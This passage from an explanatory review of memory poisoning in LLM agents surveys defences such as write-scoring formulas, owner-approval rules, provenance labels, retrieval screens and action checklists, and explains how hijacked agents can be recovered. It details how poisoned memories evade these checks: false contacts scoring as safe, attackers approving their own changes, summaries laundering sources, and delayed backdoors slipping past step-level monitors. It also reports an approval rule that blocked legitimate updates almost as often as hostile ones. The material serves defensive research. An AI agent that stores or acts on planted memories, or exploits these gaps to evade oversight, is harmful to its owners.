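| Defence | GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Kimi K2.6 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 99.8% | 64.2% | 88.6% | 95.0% | 96.2% |
| Plain instruction | 96.8 / 93.2% | 94.6 / 90.4% | 21.0 / 6.6% | 0 / 0% | 86.6 / 98.8% | 89.4 / 96.6% |
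| Optimised instruction | 0 / 2.6% | 1.2 / 15.2% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 6.2 / 64.6% | 0.4 / 25.2% |
| Markers | 69.6 / 84.0% | 4.6 / 4.8% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0% | 4.8 / 3.2% | 78.8 / 67.4% |
| Plain instruction and markers | 16.0 / 26.4% | 1.8 / 2.6% | 0 / 0% | 0 / 0.2% | 3.4 / 3.0% | 68.2 / 56.4% |

The plain instruction stopped the attack on Gemini but had almost no effect on the two GPT models. Markers worked well on Kimi and badly on DeepSeek. Once the attack had adapted, the optimised instruction did worse on Kimi than on DeepSeek. (The paper's text gives 21.8% for DeepSeek in that case, not 25.2%.) A developer who changes models would therefore have to test the defence again. Combining markers with the optimised instruction might have protected both models, but none of the four defences did this.

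With either instruction, the assistants still saved things when users directly asked them to. But a user may also want the assistant to remember something from a document, such as the dosage in a doctor's letter. A model that strictly followed the reminder about marked text would never save the dosage.

### Scoring each memory before it is saved

A separate program, rather than the agent itself, can assess each proposed memory. AM-Sentry, the defence in *When Agents Remember Too Much*, does this at three levels of strictness. At the lowest, a language model decides whether the memory would be useful.

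At the middle level, the language model gives each memory four scores from 0 to 1: how identifiable and close the source is (o), how reliable the information is (r), how much the memory resembles an instruction (t), and how useful it is (u). Ordinary code then calculates

usefulness = 0.6u + 0.4r

vulnerability = t(1 − o)

and saves the memory if usefulness is above 0.4 and vulnerability is below 0.6. An instruction (t = 1) from an untrusted email (o = 0.2) has a vulnerability of 0.8, so the code rejects it.

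Suppose an untrusted email says that the owner's accountant has a new address. The scoring guide gives contact information a t of 0.1, so vulnerability is only 0.08. If the model rates the address essential (u = 1) but unreliable (r = 0), usefulness is 0.6, and the code saves it. Facts have a t of 0, so their vulnerability is zero whoever sends them. The formula is therefore weakest against false contacts and false facts, including the entries an agent uses to decide whom to trust.

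The strictest level uses a seven-point checklist. It rejects a memory outright if the model flags the content as something that could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. The checklist also covers the source, any contradictions and whether someone could verify the claim. A second model then checks for signs that an injection has manipulated the first.

The team tested the policies on 16 attack scenarios, with five memory systems and four fairly small models. The table gives the results for descriptive attacks.

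| Write policy | Share of false memories saved |
|---|---|
| None | About 98% |
| A-MAC, an earlier policy that judges only usefulness | 84% on average |
| AM-Sentry, lowest level | About 80% on DeepSeek, 97% on GPT, nearly all on Gemini |
| AM-Sentry, middle level | 70–84% on Gemini, 71% at best on GPT, little change on DeepSeek |
| AM-Sentry, strictest level | 15% on average for GPT, DeepSeek and Gemini; 77% on Llama |

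Llama 3.1, with only 8 billion parameters, seemed unable to follow the long checklist. At the lowest level, it instead rejected many legitimate memories.

To measure the loss in performance, the team gave the agents a simulated working week of 32 emails and calendar events, then tested what they remembered and whether they used the right tools. On the memory system A-Mem, the strictest policy had little effect on DeepSeek, but strict settings lowered how closely the other models' answers matched the correct ones by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. The loss seemed larger for ExpeL, which stores past experience instead of facts.

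A week of 32 events is too short to show how often a real office would lose a genuine change of address. The team chose the weights in the formulas by intuition and didn't test attackers who knew about the checklist. Such an attacker could practise on a copy of the judge until the text passed.

Gao and colleagues (2026), in a different paper also called *MemPoison*, found that checking each memory as it is written lets in records that look harmless but become harmful when the agent retrieves them together or meets a trigger. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how a defence that learns its own rules can respond to a real attack by storing a rule that keeps blocking the attack but also causes a lasting loss of service.

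### Waiting for the owner's approval

An agent could ask its owner before it changes anything important. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a rule to OpenClaw's AGENTS.md file. Under the rule, the agent should show the owner any change that could affect future sessions and wait for approval before writing it. It should take special care with email addresses, web addresses and automatic actions. Wang and colleagues call this file protection, but the rule doesn't lock the files, so the agent can still write to them if it ignores the instruction.

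The team sent each model matching sets of hostile and legitimate updates to its memory and identity files.

| Model | Hostile updates written, no rule | Hostile updates written, with rule | Legitimate updates written, no rule | Legitimate updates written, with rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.6% | 16.8% | 100% | 13.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.5% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 97.4% | 0.0% | 100% | 0.9% |
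| Claude Opus 4.6 | 68.4% | 3.2% | 100% | 10.0% |
| Average | 87.0% | 5.0% | 100% | 6.2% |

The rule stopped nearly all hostile writes, but it stopped legitimate ones almost as completely. Sonnet even wrote slightly more of the hostile updates than of the legitimate ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that current models can't tell the two apart, and that the rule in effect stops the agent from learning.

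The rule may be less restrictive than that conclusion suggests. An agent that proposed a legitimate update and waited for an answer was following the rule, and the owner might have needed only to say yes. If so, the rule adds a question to each update rather than freezing the memory. The protection this gives depends on the owner. She would probably notice a backup location she had never used, but a bookkeeper might approve a plausible account number without checking it.

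Approval also fails if the attacker can send messages in the channel where the agent asks for it, as he could in this test, because he can then approve his own change. Requiring a PIN or password, as Windows Hello did for face templates in 2020, avoids this. Other defences for such profiles compare the directions of successive updates, or freeze updates when false alarms rise.

### Labels, separation and quarantine

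The checks described so far are meant to detect whether an entry is true or safe. The store can instead record where each entry came from and limit what the agent may do with it. Dash and colleagues propose several measures of this kind but don't test them.

The simplest defense is a provenance label. In the payment example, the entry would record the supplier's new account number, the date of the outside email it came from, and the fact that nobody at the firm had confirmed it. The assistant could then tell the bookkeeper where the number came from instead of presenting it as fact. If the firm later had to roll back its memory store, the label would also help the firm find other entries from the same source.

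The program around the model should write the source label, because it can track which text came from an email and which from the user. The model often can't distinguish the two once both are in its context window, and a hostile document can include a false statement that it came from the owner. AM-Sentry has this weakness because it uses a language model to assign source scores.

A label also has to stay with the information when an agent rewrites it. If an agent summarises a hostile email and the system labels the summary as the agent's own work, the email's false claim gains authority it shouldn't have. Promptfoo's *Long-Term Memory Authority Laundering*, an entry in a vendor's catalogue of attacks, lists agents that summarise untrusted text into memory among the affected systems. It also lists systems that authorise actions by scoring how trustworthy the content is, or by relying on a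 record of origin that an attacker can alter.

A cautious system could give every summary the label of its least trusted source, but untrusted labels would then spread quickly. If 10% of entries come from outside and each summary combines ten entries at random, about 65% of summaries (1 − 0.9¹⁰) would include outside material, and the agent would have to treat them all as doubtful.

Separating outside text from the user's statements goes further. In the notation used earlier, the write function W normally processes the user's query q together with an attached document d. A strict system would run W on q alone:

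S′ = S ∪ W(q)

A false statement in a document could then never enter the store by itself. Unlike markers in a prompt, this safeguard doesn't depend on the model following instructions. But the assistant would forget everything it read in emails and files unless the user repeated it. A less restrictive design would keep outside facts in a separate part of the store, where the agent could use them to answer questions but not to choose where to send money or files. Neither design would stop an impostor who writes as the user, like the one who fooled Ash.

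Quarantine holds a suspicious entry until the user or a second source confirms it. The second source has to be independent, because an attacker who can send one email can send another to confirm it. A delay without confirmation isn't enough, since a false memory may have no effect until a relevant request arrives.

Expiry dates limit how long a false entry stays in memory. Suppose the bookkeeper asks about a supplier once every 30 days on average, at random times. If unconfirmed entries expire after seven days, there is about a 21% chance that she asks before the false number is deleted. The chance is 63% with a 30-day limit and 95% with a 90-day limit. A genuine account number would be deleted just as quickly, so the seven-day limit would make the assistant nearly useless for this task. If a false entry causes the assistant to rewrite it, as in the zombie attack, each copy could also get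 a new date unless copies inherit the original one.

### An owner record the agent can't edit

Some records change so rarely that the agent doesn't need to write them. The software could give the agent read-only access to the owner's account ID, her recovery contact and the rule for approving changes. A false sentence in an email might still mislead the model for one session, but it couldn't change these records.

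Instructing the agent not to edit the file would give much weaker protection, because a script could still change it, as in the MemoryTrap attack. To prevent that, the operating system would have to allow changes only from an account that neither the agent nor its scripts can use.

Protecting an owner record takes the owner little work, since she would need to update it by hand only when she changed accounts. Protecting her backup location and her accountant's address too would stop the agent from being misled about them, but each protected entry adds to what she must maintain herself. A correct owner record also does not protect against a false refund habit in MEMORY.md.

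### Checking memories when the agent retrieves them

When the agent retrieves a memory, a check can take into account the request the memory is about to influence. AM-Sentry's retrieval screen uses a language model to drop memories that are irrelevant to the request, contain orders, contradict trusted information, or contain unverifiable claims from an untrusted source.

Without any defence, GhostWriter changed the agents' behaviour in about 60% of attempts. *When Agents Remember Too Much* reports that combining the strictest write policy with the retrieval screen reduced average success to below 12% on three of the models and about 20% on Llama. It is unclear how much the screen added on the first three, because the write policy alone admitted only 15% of false memories there. If 60% of those had worked, the success rate without the screen would have been about 9%. The screen's benefit is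 clearer on Llama, which had saved 77% of the false memories.

The test for contradictions favours entries already treated as trusted. If a false owner address is one of them, the screen could discard the owner's real address for contradicting it.

A-MemGuard, a defence from 2025, looks for consensus among related memories. If nine records of past refunds show the agent asking for confirmation and a tenth shows it going ahead without asking, the tenth looks suspicious. *When Agents Remember Too Much* objects that this doesn't work for stored facts, because an account number has no line of reasoning to compare with others. Consensus also needs a majority of genuine records. In the MemoryGraft experiment, nearly half of the retrieved records were poisoned, so a slightly stronger attack could have made the genuine records look like the exceptions.

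Another approach, used by the detector in *DriftGuard* (2026), is to measure how much each memory changes the agent's behaviour. The obvious method is to run the task with all the retrieved memories, then rerun it without each one in turn and compare the results. *DriftGuard* notes that this takes one rerun per retrieved memory, and each rerun generates the agent's actions again. An agent that retrieves 50 entries would have to do the task 50 more times.

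Leaving out one memory at a time can also miss a false memory that has been copied. If the agent retrieves two copies of a false address, removing either one doesn't change its answer, because it still has the other. A large effect also doesn't prove that a memory is false, since a true note that a user is vegetarian should change every dinner suggestion.

### Checking before the agent acts

Sending a file or issuing a refund is usually the last point at which software can prevent harm. Wang and colleagues tested a checklist called GuardianClaw, which they installed as a skill. Before any action with serious consequences, it has the agent check whether:

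- the owner gave a clear, specific instruction for it, as opposed to a stored note or habit suggesting it
- the agent could undo it
- it affects one item or many
- soft wording such as "routine" hides what it does
- the instruction makes sense coming from its source

They compared this checklist with two simpler defences on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model that had been easiest to attack. One added general safety principles to AGENTS.md, and the other added facts about risk to MEMORY.md, such as the fact that refunds are irreversible. The table shows how often the agent took the harmful action.

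| Defence | Clean store | Poisoned knowledge | Poisoned identity | Poisoned capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 89.2% | 85.4% | 88.5% |
| Facts about risk | 8.3% | 35.8% | 36.2% | 76.9% |
| Safety principles | 13.3% | 55.0% | 49.2% | 75.4% |
| Checklist installed but not loaded | 16.7% | 71.7% | 76.2% | 83.1% |
| Checklist loaded at the start of each session | 1.7% | 17.5% | 9.2% | 63.8% |

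The checklist probably works well against identity poisoning because it stops stored notes from authorising an action by themselves. The false backup location may still be in USER.md, but the agent now asks the owner about it before uploading her keys. Asking counted as a successful defence, so the 9.2% is accurate only if she would notice the wrong address. All the test cases were harmful, so the results don't show how often the checklist would interrupt ordinary work.

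The agent rarely used the checklist unless the researchers loaded it at the start of the session, even though its description listed the kinds of action it was for. Wang and colleagues recommend loading it automatically. An attacker who can change the agent's skills or startup instructions might then try to remove the checklist, so it needs the same protection as the owner record.

The checklist did much less against poisoned skills. Of the capability cases, 14 used a script, which the agent usually runs without reading, and 12 used text in the skill's description. If every script still worked, the text instructions must have succeeded about 22% of the time, down from 75% without a defence. Wang and colleagues recommend signed code, sandboxes and human approval for scripts.

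Comparing a memory with an authoritative record can also stop an attack at this stage. In *An RL Framework for Persistent Memory Attacks on LLM Agents*, a Stanford student project, Arora and Menon trained an attacker to plant memories that an agent would store and retrieve. The agent could look up facts with tools, and it often gave the correct value even after retrieving the false memory. This kind of check protects a supplier's account number if the firm has a reliable supplier database, but it probably doesn't protect an owner's choice of backup location.

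A downstream monitor can watch the order of the agent's actions without judging any text. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied agents that use a visible memory tool to look up where to send information. For an attack to succeed, the agent had to recall a fact before sending an email, which left a recognisable sequence in the logs. An agent such as HERMES loads its memory into the prompt, so the logs would show no separate recall. The same sequence could occur when an owner asks her agent to email a saved contact.

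### Why one check can miss a delayed attack

Many security tests check an agent's behavior right after it reads something suspicious. If it behaves normally, the testers may conclude that the attack failed, even though the agent has stored a false entry that no request has retrieved yet.

A researcher at the University of Regina and Hadis Karimipour of the University of Calgary studied 2,614 simulated multi-step attacks of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoors that wait for a trigger, and slow drift. In an article republished by Stuff, the Regina researcher reports that checks of individual steps could miss backdoors and slow drift until their effects appeared in later interactions.

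Backdoors and slow drift probably evade such checks for different reasons. An agent with a backdoor may behave entirely normally until the trigger, so a monitor has nothing to find before then. In slow drift, each step differs only slightly from the one before, so a monitor can detect the change only by comparing the latest step with a much earlier one.

Some attacks looked suspicious at one stage and less so at a later one, before they took effect. A team that saw the warning signs fade might wrongly decide that the agent had recovered. The article gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how much monitoring the whole sequence would improve detection. The attacks were also simulated.

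Monitoring an agent for longer requires keeping logs of many sessions and deciding when to stop. If the request that would activate a false entry comes once every 90 days on average, a team that watches for 30 days has a 28% chance of seeing it. Testers can shorten the wait by making the request themselves, but they have to guess what that request is.

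## How can the rightful user regain control?

An agent whose files list a stranger as its owner may reject the real owner's message that the record is false. But an agent with a correct record should reject the same message from an impostor. In both cases, someone who doesn't match the record claims that it is wrong, so the record can't settle the question. Proof of ownership has to come from somewhere the attacker couldn't change through the agent.

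### One message from the owner

Case 7 of *Agents of Chaos* shows that recovery is much easier while the agent still recognises its owner. The agent Ash had published a document naming six researchers without their consent. One of them, Alex, complained and rejected each remedy as too small. Ash removed names, email addresses and research descriptions from MEMORY.md and its daily logs, then showed Alex a list of the changes. It refused to delete the whole file, but agreed to leave the server and stopped answering other people.

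A second researcher then found that Ash could still identify Alex. Shapira and colleagues explain that Ash had removed the names from its files, but the open session still contained the whole conversation. A false owner record would likewise remain in an open session after being deleted from the files. If the agent later compacted that session, it might write the deleted record back to the store.

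Ash had spent over an hour promising to leave the server when its owner, Chris, told it that the server was Ash's and that it should remove anyone who wanted Ash gone. Ash replied that it would stay. Shapira and colleagues don't say why one message was enough, but presumably Ash still recognised Chris as its owner.

### Proof from outside the store

An owner whom the agent no longer recognises needs another kind of proof.

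| Proof | Why it helps | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A password, security key or saved code that the agent can't change | Poisoning the agent's memory doesn't affect it | The attacker has stolen it |
| A permanent account ID, held where the agent can't edit it | A copied display name doesn't match it | The attacker has taken over the account |
| An administrator with direct access to the store | The administrator can correct the record without the agent's consent | The administrator believes the wrong person |
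| Fresh enrolment after a separate identity check | It doesn't rely on the old profile | The service never verified who the user was |

An administrator can make the repair but still has to decide who the rightful user is. Online services face the same problem when a customer loses her login.

NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) set out rules for that situation. They cover people's accounts with online services, so applying them to agents is an analogy. They recognise four main ways to recover an account:

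- a code that the user saved earlier, preferably offline
- a code that the service sends to an address on file
- a code that the service sends to a trusted person the user has chosen
- a repeat of the original identity check

To regain control of an account at the middle of NIST's three security levels, the user needs either two codes obtained by different methods, one code plus a login factor that still works, or a repeat of the identity check.

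This rule would stop an attacker who had replaced only the owner's recovery email. If he had also replaced her trusted contact, he could obtain two codes by different methods and pass. NIST requires the service to send a confirmation code to any new recovery address that it hasn't already verified. Entering that code proves that someone reads messages at the address, but not that the owner chose it. If someone may have poisoned the contact records, the saved code and the identity check are safer.

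### Stop the agent first

The owner can start a repair after proving their identity, but the order of the steps matters. The example sequence below combines NIST's rules with separate studies of agent memory to show how the steps depend on one another. Nobody seems to have tested the sequence as a whole.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2 September | The system saves a clean snapshot |
| 3 September | A hostile email makes the agent record the attacker's address as the owner's |
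| 10 September | The owner tells the agent about her new accountant |
| 20 September | The agent writes a skill that sends a weekly report to the attacker's address |
| 28 September | The system makes its latest weekly backup |
| 5 October | The owner finds that the agent rejects her orders |

Last week's backup is no use here, because it contains both the false address and the skill.

Someone with direct access should first stop the agent from writing to its store or acting on anything outside it. This includes stopping scheduled tasks, which could otherwise overwrite the owner's repairs. The service should also suspend any login the attacker may have.

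Freezing an agent can reasonably require less proof than recovering it. NIST requires only one login factor to report a compromised credential, and notes that failing to cancel one usually does more harm than cancelling one by mistake. An impostor could abuse the lower requirement to freeze someone's agent, but wouldn't gain control of it.

Once the agent has stopped, the owner proves who she is by one of the outside methods. She or the administrator then copies the store, the logs and the open sessions to a place the agent can't write to. They do this before changing anything, because cleaning up first could destroy the evidence of when the attack began and what else it had changed. After making the copies, they close the sessions.

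### Finding the first bad write

Investigators can work backwards from an agent's action. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which a command to delete the agent's workspace entered memory disguised as a maintenance rule. The audit started with the tool call that ran the command and traced it to a retrieved memory, then to the write that created that memory, and finally to outside input that the agent had mistaken for a user preference.

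In the example, the investigators would trace the weekly report to the skill, the skill to the false address, and the address to the email of 3 September. If the logs were missing but daily snapshots existed, they could check the middle snapshot and keep halving the range. They would need at most six checks to find which of the 33 days the address first appeared on.

That search works only if the false entry kept recognisable wording and stayed in the store. It may also find a later entry that the agent derived from an earlier one. *MemLineage* (2026) describes how an attacker can plant pieces of a claim in several untrusted sources and wait for the agent to combine them. The agent then saves the result under its own name. If the user stops searching at that entry, they will miss the sources, and the agent might combine them again.

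### Restoring an old state and replaying the rest

The latest safe state in the example is the snapshot of 2 September. In *ChronoMem*, Su, Zuo and colleagues (2026) built a system that can restore earlier states because it saves a snapshot of the whole memory after every write. The user can choose a state by giving its version number or describing it in ordinary language.

Descriptions were an unreliable way to identify a version. Given a description, the system chose the exact version 20.5% of the time on LoCoMo, a set of very long conversations. On a second benchmark, the figure is 33.4% in the results table but 39.4% in the text. An owner recovering from an attack would therefore do better to find the version number first.

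A real restore still worked much better than telling the model to behave as if the later conversations hadn't happened. With Llama-3.1-8B on LoCoMo, answers about the earlier state scored 36.1% for overlap with the correct answers after a restore, and 2.3% with only the instruction. These were ordinary conversations, so the tests don't measure recovery from poisoning. ChronoMem also deletes every version after the one it restores, which is another reason to copy the evidence first.

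The restored agent's memory doesn't include the accountant whom the owner mentioned on 10 September. The owner can replay that update after confirming it, but should leave out the false address and the skill. Replayed instructions also need to keep their dates, because the agent could otherwise act on one that has expired. In an example from *MemSecBench*, an agent reads on 30 May that a payment procedure is valid until 30 June, but stores it without the end date. On 13 July, it sends a payment to an obsolete account.

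An old snapshot may also contain permissions that the owner has since withdrawn. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* proposes a rule for this:

L(rollback(Mₜ, t₀)) = Pₜ(L(Mₜ₀))

Here Mₜ is the current memory, Mₜ₀ is the memory at the earlier time t₀, L selects the part that the agent uses, and Pₜ applies the current deletions and access rules. Restoring a snapshot from before an employee left therefore doesn't give her access again. But if the attacker changed the access rules to exclude the owner, Pₜ would exclude the owner from the restored copy too, so the administrator has to remove disputed changes from the current rules before applying them.

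### Repairing only what the poison affected

Restoring all memory to an earlier state can discard weeks of good work. *From Faulty Memories to Corrected Actions* (2026) describes a narrower repair for use once someone has identified the faulty memories. The method builds a graph of which memories led to which claims, plans and actions, then follows the links forward from the faulty ones. It keeps anything that has independent support from a trusted source and reruns the affected steps that matter to the answer. According to the survey, this improved immediate recovery and used fewer resources, but some errors came back. The method can't recall an email or reverse a payment, so the owner has to deal with those separately.

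An owner could also ask the agent to clean up its own memory. *MemSecBench* tested this on 24 combinations of agent, memory system and model, using the same neutral request, which did not name the poison. On average, the agents removed the poison and kept every required good memory in 56.1% of successfully poisoned cases. The rate ranged from 21% to 93% across combinations. With GPT-5.5 and the A-MEM memory system, it was 93% on OpenClaw but only 24% on Hermes, so a good result in one product is little evidence of how another will perform.

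If memory entries have reliable source labels, software can delete everything from a suspect source. *memorywire* compared seven recovery procedures using a score that combines removing the poison, keeping useful memories and preventing the poison from returning. Deleting entries from untrusted sources scored highest, at 0.64 out of 1. Detectors that looked for suspicious content scored 0.036, barely better than doing nothing. However, the author was testing his own software on his own benchmark. *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) also found that filtering by source fails after summarizing has removed the record of where the content came from.

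### Summaries, skills and copies

In the example, deleting the false address from USER.md would leave it in the 20 September skill. *When Self-Evolution Backfires* (2026) defines a skill's descendants as all later skills that the agent wrote with that skill in its context. The survey describes a study of agents learning over several rounds, in which removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Removing all their descendants as well recovered more, but not all of it.

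To remove entries derived from a poisoned one, the system needs a record of what the agent read when it wrote each entry. *MemLineage* signs entries and links them to their sources. According to the survey, the product Zep Agent Skills links skills to the task records that support them. If someone deletes one of those records, the product hides the dependent skills from search until they are repaired.

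*Forget the Lineage* (2026) describes a method that encrypts each memory with a key that depends on the keys of its sources, so destroying a source's key makes everything derived from it unreadable. In tests on 128 conversation sessions, an attacker who had every file and all the current keys recovered all 35 deleted secrets after ordinary deletion, but none when this method was used. The tests covered secrets rather than poison, but removing poison also requires reaching the memories derived from it.

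The method can also destroy a great deal of good material. If an entry draws on f messages and the owner deletes a random share p of all messages, the chance that the entry survives is about

(1 − p)^f

If 1% of messages are deleted, an entry based on four messages has a 96% chance of surviving, but one based on 137 has only a 25% chance. In the experiment, deleting 1% of messages erased 74.8% of derived memories because the typical summary drew on more than a hundred messages. In a similar test described in the survey, an agent that summarised four messages at a time lost only 3.8%. Basing each summary on fewer messages therefore preserves more memories during later repairs.

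Sometimes a single sentence in memory contains both good and bad material. *When Non-Adversarial Noise Hurts Learning* (2026) describes a learned rule with one useful clause and another that came from irrelevant text. The agent cited the rule on 75 of 80 test questions and answered 56 of those 75 correctly, so deleting it would have discarded something useful. The owner would do better to have the agent rewrite such a rule from clean sources.

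Marking an entry as withdrawn may not be enough either. According to *Selection Integrity for LLM Graph Memory* (2026), *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) found that memory systems did not enforce withdrawals when retrieving entries. Before the agent resumes work, someone should ask questions that would previously have returned the false entry and check what reaches the model.

### New credentials and a new reference profile

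The owner should replace passwords, access keys and recovery codes after the restore, because the snapshot could bring back old ones. She also needs to check every recovery address and trusted contact, and end any session the attacker opened. If she changed her password but left the attacker's address as a recovery contact, he could request a new code.

Any downstream monitor also needs checking, since it may have learned from the attacker's behaviour. Its notes and risk scores may still mark the owner as an intruder. For a face or fingerprint, the safest course is to delete the stored template and enrol again after a separate identity check. Under NIST's strictest recovery rule, the service compares the person with a biometric sample collected at the original in-person check. A service that kept only an updated template couldn't make that comparison safely, because the attacker might have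 shifted the template.

A behaviour profile takes longer to rebuild. The monitor can start with activity from before the first bad write and add new sessions where the owner has logged in with a fresh credential. Until it has enough data, its alarms should trigger a request for that credential rather than an automatic lockout.

### When recovery is the way in

An impostor can use the same recovery process by claiming to be a locked-out owner. Attackers did roughly this when they took over Instagram accounts through Meta's support assistant. An impostor who once had access might also claim that someone has poisoned the store and ask for a rollback to a date before the real owner removed that access.

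Stricter recovery checks block more impostors, but they also lock out more rightful owners. Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance of obtaining any given recovery code, and the owner has a 90% chance of having it available. If the codes are independent, requiring two reduces the attacker's chance to 0.25% and the owner's to 81%. If both codes go to the same phone, a thief who has the phone gets both, so the second code adds little protection.

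NIST requires a notice after every account recovery, and services must support at least two notification addresses per account. If the only other address on file is the one that received the recovery code, the service must also send a letter. For an agent with a disputed owner record, it would make sense to also send the notice to addresses that were on file before the dispute. A waiting period would give the real owner time to object, and freezing the agent during that period would prevent further harm.

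Some services accept that a few users will never regain access to their accounts. IDPro, a professional association for digital identity, cites Reddit, where a user who has lost her password, login devices and backup codes loses the account for good. A provider of agents could offer such a user a new agent with an empty memory store and keep the old one frozen. She would lose what the old agent had learned, but an impostor who made the same request would get none of her data.
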